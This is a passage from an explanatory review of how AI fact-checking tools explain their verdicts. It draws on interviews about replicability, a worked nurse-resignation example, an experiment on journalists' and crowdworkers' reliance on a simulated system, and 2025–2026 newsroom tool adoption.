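The most prominent theme in the interviews was replicability, which means giving enough detail for another person to repeat the check. One Polish fact-checker described telling readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to turn to. Another avoided paid AI detection tools so that readers could run the same test. The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles also requires members to document and source their work well enough for others to replicate the findings, according to the network's *State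 of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026).

The interviewees wanted explanations of AI systems in similar terms. One tool had referred the American journalist to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not follow. She would rather learn that a tool had searched all of someone's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords. Seven interviewees also wanted to know about the training data, including its languages, so they could judge when a tool was likely to fail.

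A language model doesn't reason the way a fact-checker does, so an explanation in a fact-checker's terms may misrepresent how the model reached its verdict. The interviewees disagreed about how much this matters. Three wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if they did not represent the tool's inner workings. The American journalist worried that a model might be "hallucinating the methodology". Her worry seems justified, because an invented list of searches would mislead anyone who tried to repeat them. Developers can avoid invented lists by having ordinary program code record each search the system runs and each page it retrieves. This record would be accurate because the model would not write it, but it would not show how much each page influenced the verdict.

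Fact-checkers' own articles also leave out some of the research process. The Polish director said that research can be chaotic but that the article should proceed step by step. Readers therefore get a clear argument for the conclusion, but it may differ from how the fact-checker reached it. This is usually enough for checking the claim. If official figures contradict a minister, it hardly matters what first made the fact-checker suspicious. Similarly, a detector's explanation usually doesn't have to show how the detector reached its verdict if someone is using it to check one claim, but it does if they are deciding whether to trust the detector's next verdict.

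### One claim without enough evidence

Fact-checkers write different explanations for different verdicts. For a false claim, they show why it is false and where the mistake came from, such as a misquotation or selective use of data. Half-true claims need more context and usually a longer article. When evidence is missing, they contact officials or academics. If that fails, some drop the claim, while others publish what they have because readers may learn that a popular belief has no good data behind it.

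Suppose a politician says that a fifth of the nurses in a region's public hospitals have resigned since January. An automated system finds the health ministry's staffing figures, which end in December, and a news story in which a union official gives the same number without a source. If the system explains only its verdict, the fact-checker might get this: "Not enough information. The evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Confidence: 71%." This is accurate, but the fact-checker would have to start the research again. A replicable explanation would need much more:

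| Part of the explanation | What it would contain for this claim |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | Resignations from the region's public hospitals since 1 January, as a share of the nurses employed on that date |
| Searches | The search terms, the websites and databases searched, and the date |
| Sources | Links to the ministry's table and the news story, saved copies of both, and a list of rejected sources with reasons |
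| Specific evidence | The number of nurses in December, and the union official's exact words |
| Weaknesses | The ministry's figures end too early, and the official and the politician may have taken their number from the same place |
| Missing information | The number of resignations since January |
| Next step | Ask the ministry for newer figures, and ask the politician and the union where they got theirs |
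| Path to the verdict | Which step produced "not enough information", and what the 71% measures |

Current systems that search the web could provide the searches and sources fairly easily by keeping a log. The weaknesses and missing information are harder to provide, because the system has to work out what evidence would settle the claim. A model may also report that no newer figures exist when its search has missed them. The fact-checker could notice this from the log, for example by seeing that the system never searched the regional health authority's website.

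Web pages and search results change, so saved copies of them matter. Running the same language model again might also produce a different verdict. For fact-checkers, replication requires that a person can follow the evidence to the same conclusion, even if the system doesn't repeat its output exactly.

Including the details needed for replication makes an explanation longer, which conflicts with brevity, one of Kotonya and Toni's eight desirable properties of explanations. Warren and colleagues argue that developers should not cut these details for brevity. A short summary with the full record below it would probably meet both needs.

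Developers have begun generating longer output. The 2026 CheckThat! competition included a task on generating full fact-checking articles, and *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes work on it. A generated article is long enough to include everything in the table, but nobody could replicate the check if the model had made up its sources.

### The same explanations for journalists and laypeople

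The interviews record what fact-checkers want, which may not be what improves their work. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of explanations on 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Each participant rated the truthfulness of eight news items about the environment, crime or gender, then saw a simulated AI system's rating and could change their own rating. The system was wrong about two of the eight.

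One group in the experiment saw only the system's rating. A second also saw a readability score and highlights of emotional language and of statements relevant to the truth of the story. A third saw the rating with a written justification. People had produced the highlights and justifications, partly from material on the fact-checking site Snopes, so these explanations were probably better than a real system's would be.

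| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| AI system | 75% | – |

The improvement was statistically significant for crowdworkers but not for journalists. These figures combine all three groups, including people who saw no explanation, so the nine-point gain is not the effect of explanations alone.

Schmitt and colleagues compared the explanations by measuring the accuracy gap between journalists and crowdworkers in each group. Journalists were significantly more accurate among people who saw highlights (*p* = 0.02), but not among those who saw written justifications (*p* = 0.32). The researchers conclude that written justifications brought laypeople close to the level of experts. This may be true, but the evidence is weak because each group had only seven to ten journalists, so the test could easily have missed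 a real difference. The gap was also not significant among people who saw only the rating (*p* = 0.06). Comparing crowdworkers with and without justifications directly would be more informative.

The journalists also had little to gain from this system. Their accuracy of 88% means they judged about seven of the eight items correctly, while the system got six right. They could improve only by accepting its rating on the few items they had wrong and rejecting its mistakes on the others. Explanations might therefore still help journalists if the system were more accurate or the subjects were unfamiliar.

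Schmitt and colleagues measured how far each person followed the system with the formula

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / (*R*ₐᵢ − *R*₀)

where *R*₀ is the person's first rating, *R*₁ is the second and *R*ₐᵢ is the system's. They limited the result to between 0 and 1. For example, if a journalist first rates a story 80% true, sees a system rating of 20% and moves to 50%, the score is (50 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.5.

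Journalists and crowdworkers both followed the system less when it was wrong, and journalists followed its mistakes much less than crowdworkers did. Even so, both groups became less accurate on the two mislabelled items after seeing the system's output. Expertise therefore seems to reduce over-reliance without preventing it. Over-reliance might be greater with subtler stories, because the researchers chose a clearly true item and a clearly false one to make the mistakes easier to spot.

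The journalists rated the system's output as significantly more useful when it came with explanations, but the system barely changed their accuracy overall. Professionals' ratings can therefore be as misleading as the public's, which is a reason to be cautious about what professionals say they want in interviews.

Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) analysed the experiment further in *Beyond Transparency*. Accuracy varied more among people who saw written justifications, perhaps because free text leaves more room for interpretation. In answers to open questions, 20.3% of participants who saw only the rating asked for more explanation of the system's score, compared with 10.0% of those who saw highlights and 8.3% of those who saw justifications. When asked how they usually judge an article, participants most often mentioned the source's reputation, in about 69% of answers. Fact-checkers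 also care about sources, but they try to look beyond the publisher to the original data.

None of the three versions included a record of searches or the short extracts of evidence that members of the public used often in the later experiment by Warren and colleagues. The journalists were also not necessarily fact-checkers. This experiment therefore did not test whether a replicable explanation would help professional fact-checkers.

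### Tools in newsrooms in 2025 and 2026

The interview study had only ten participants, three of whom worked in Poland. All the interviews were in English, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to volunteer. Warren and colleagues found no new themes after the eighth interview, which suggests that more interviews of the same kind would have added little. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024), a larger study of 38 people at 29 organisations, also found concern about a lack of transparency. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, still list transparency among the concerns about these tools.

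Fact-checkers' use of AI has grown quickly since the interviews. In February 2026, the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries about their work in 2025. It found that 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work and another 27.7% had tested them without adopting them. The share that used no AI fell from 20% in 2024 to 5.1%. The most common uses were research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%). A shortage of reliable tools was a barrier for 44.5% of organisations. These figures are weak evidence about the demand for explanations, since a fact-checker can check a translation without knowing how the tool produced it. Only 40% of the organisations that answered a question on disclosure tell readers when AI has played a significant part in a fact-check, though about half said the question did not apply to them.

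Some newsrooms have helped design and test verification tools. In vera.ai, a European research project that ended in 2025, broadcasters and researchers held design workshops and evaluation sessions with more than 50 people from journalism, design and academia. *Completing vera.ai*, an account by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reports that these sessions made the tools easier to use and taught the team what makes journalists trust them. More than 160,000 people a week were using the project's browser plug-in in early 2026, so many people find it worth using, but the account doesn't report whether it helped them make fewer mistakes.

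Several of the project's tools still return likelihoods, according to the EBU's *And that's a wrap! Conclusion of the veraAI project* (2025). The detector of machine-written text gives a separate likelihood for each portion of a text, so a fact-checker at least knows where to look. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a related tool, designed with a panel of journalists and fact-checkers, that combines results from several services instead of giving a single "fake" or "real" label. Users cannot replicate either kind of result unless they can also find out how the detectors work. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* found that most online detection tools provided too little information about their development for people to evaluate the results.

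Other tests have been smaller or at an earlier stage. The BBC's *Deepfake detection for journalism* (2025) describes how selected journalists at BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, tried a prototype and helped refine it. Five experts each spent about 30 minutes testing *Skeptik* (2025), a tool that underlines possible fallacies in news articles and adds counterarguments, on three case studies. They mostly liked it, but short sessions with prepared examples can't show how the tool would perform in daily work.

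No published newsroom trial from these two years seems to measure whether explanations make professional fact-checks faster or more accurate. Such a trial could give fact-checkers real claims with either a verdict alone or a replicable explanation. It could measure how long they take, how many of the system's mistakes they publish, and whether a colleague can repeat the check. Recruitment would be difficult because there were only 439 independent fact-checking projects worldwide in May 2024, according to a count cited by Warren and colleagues, so researchers would probably need each participant to check many claims.
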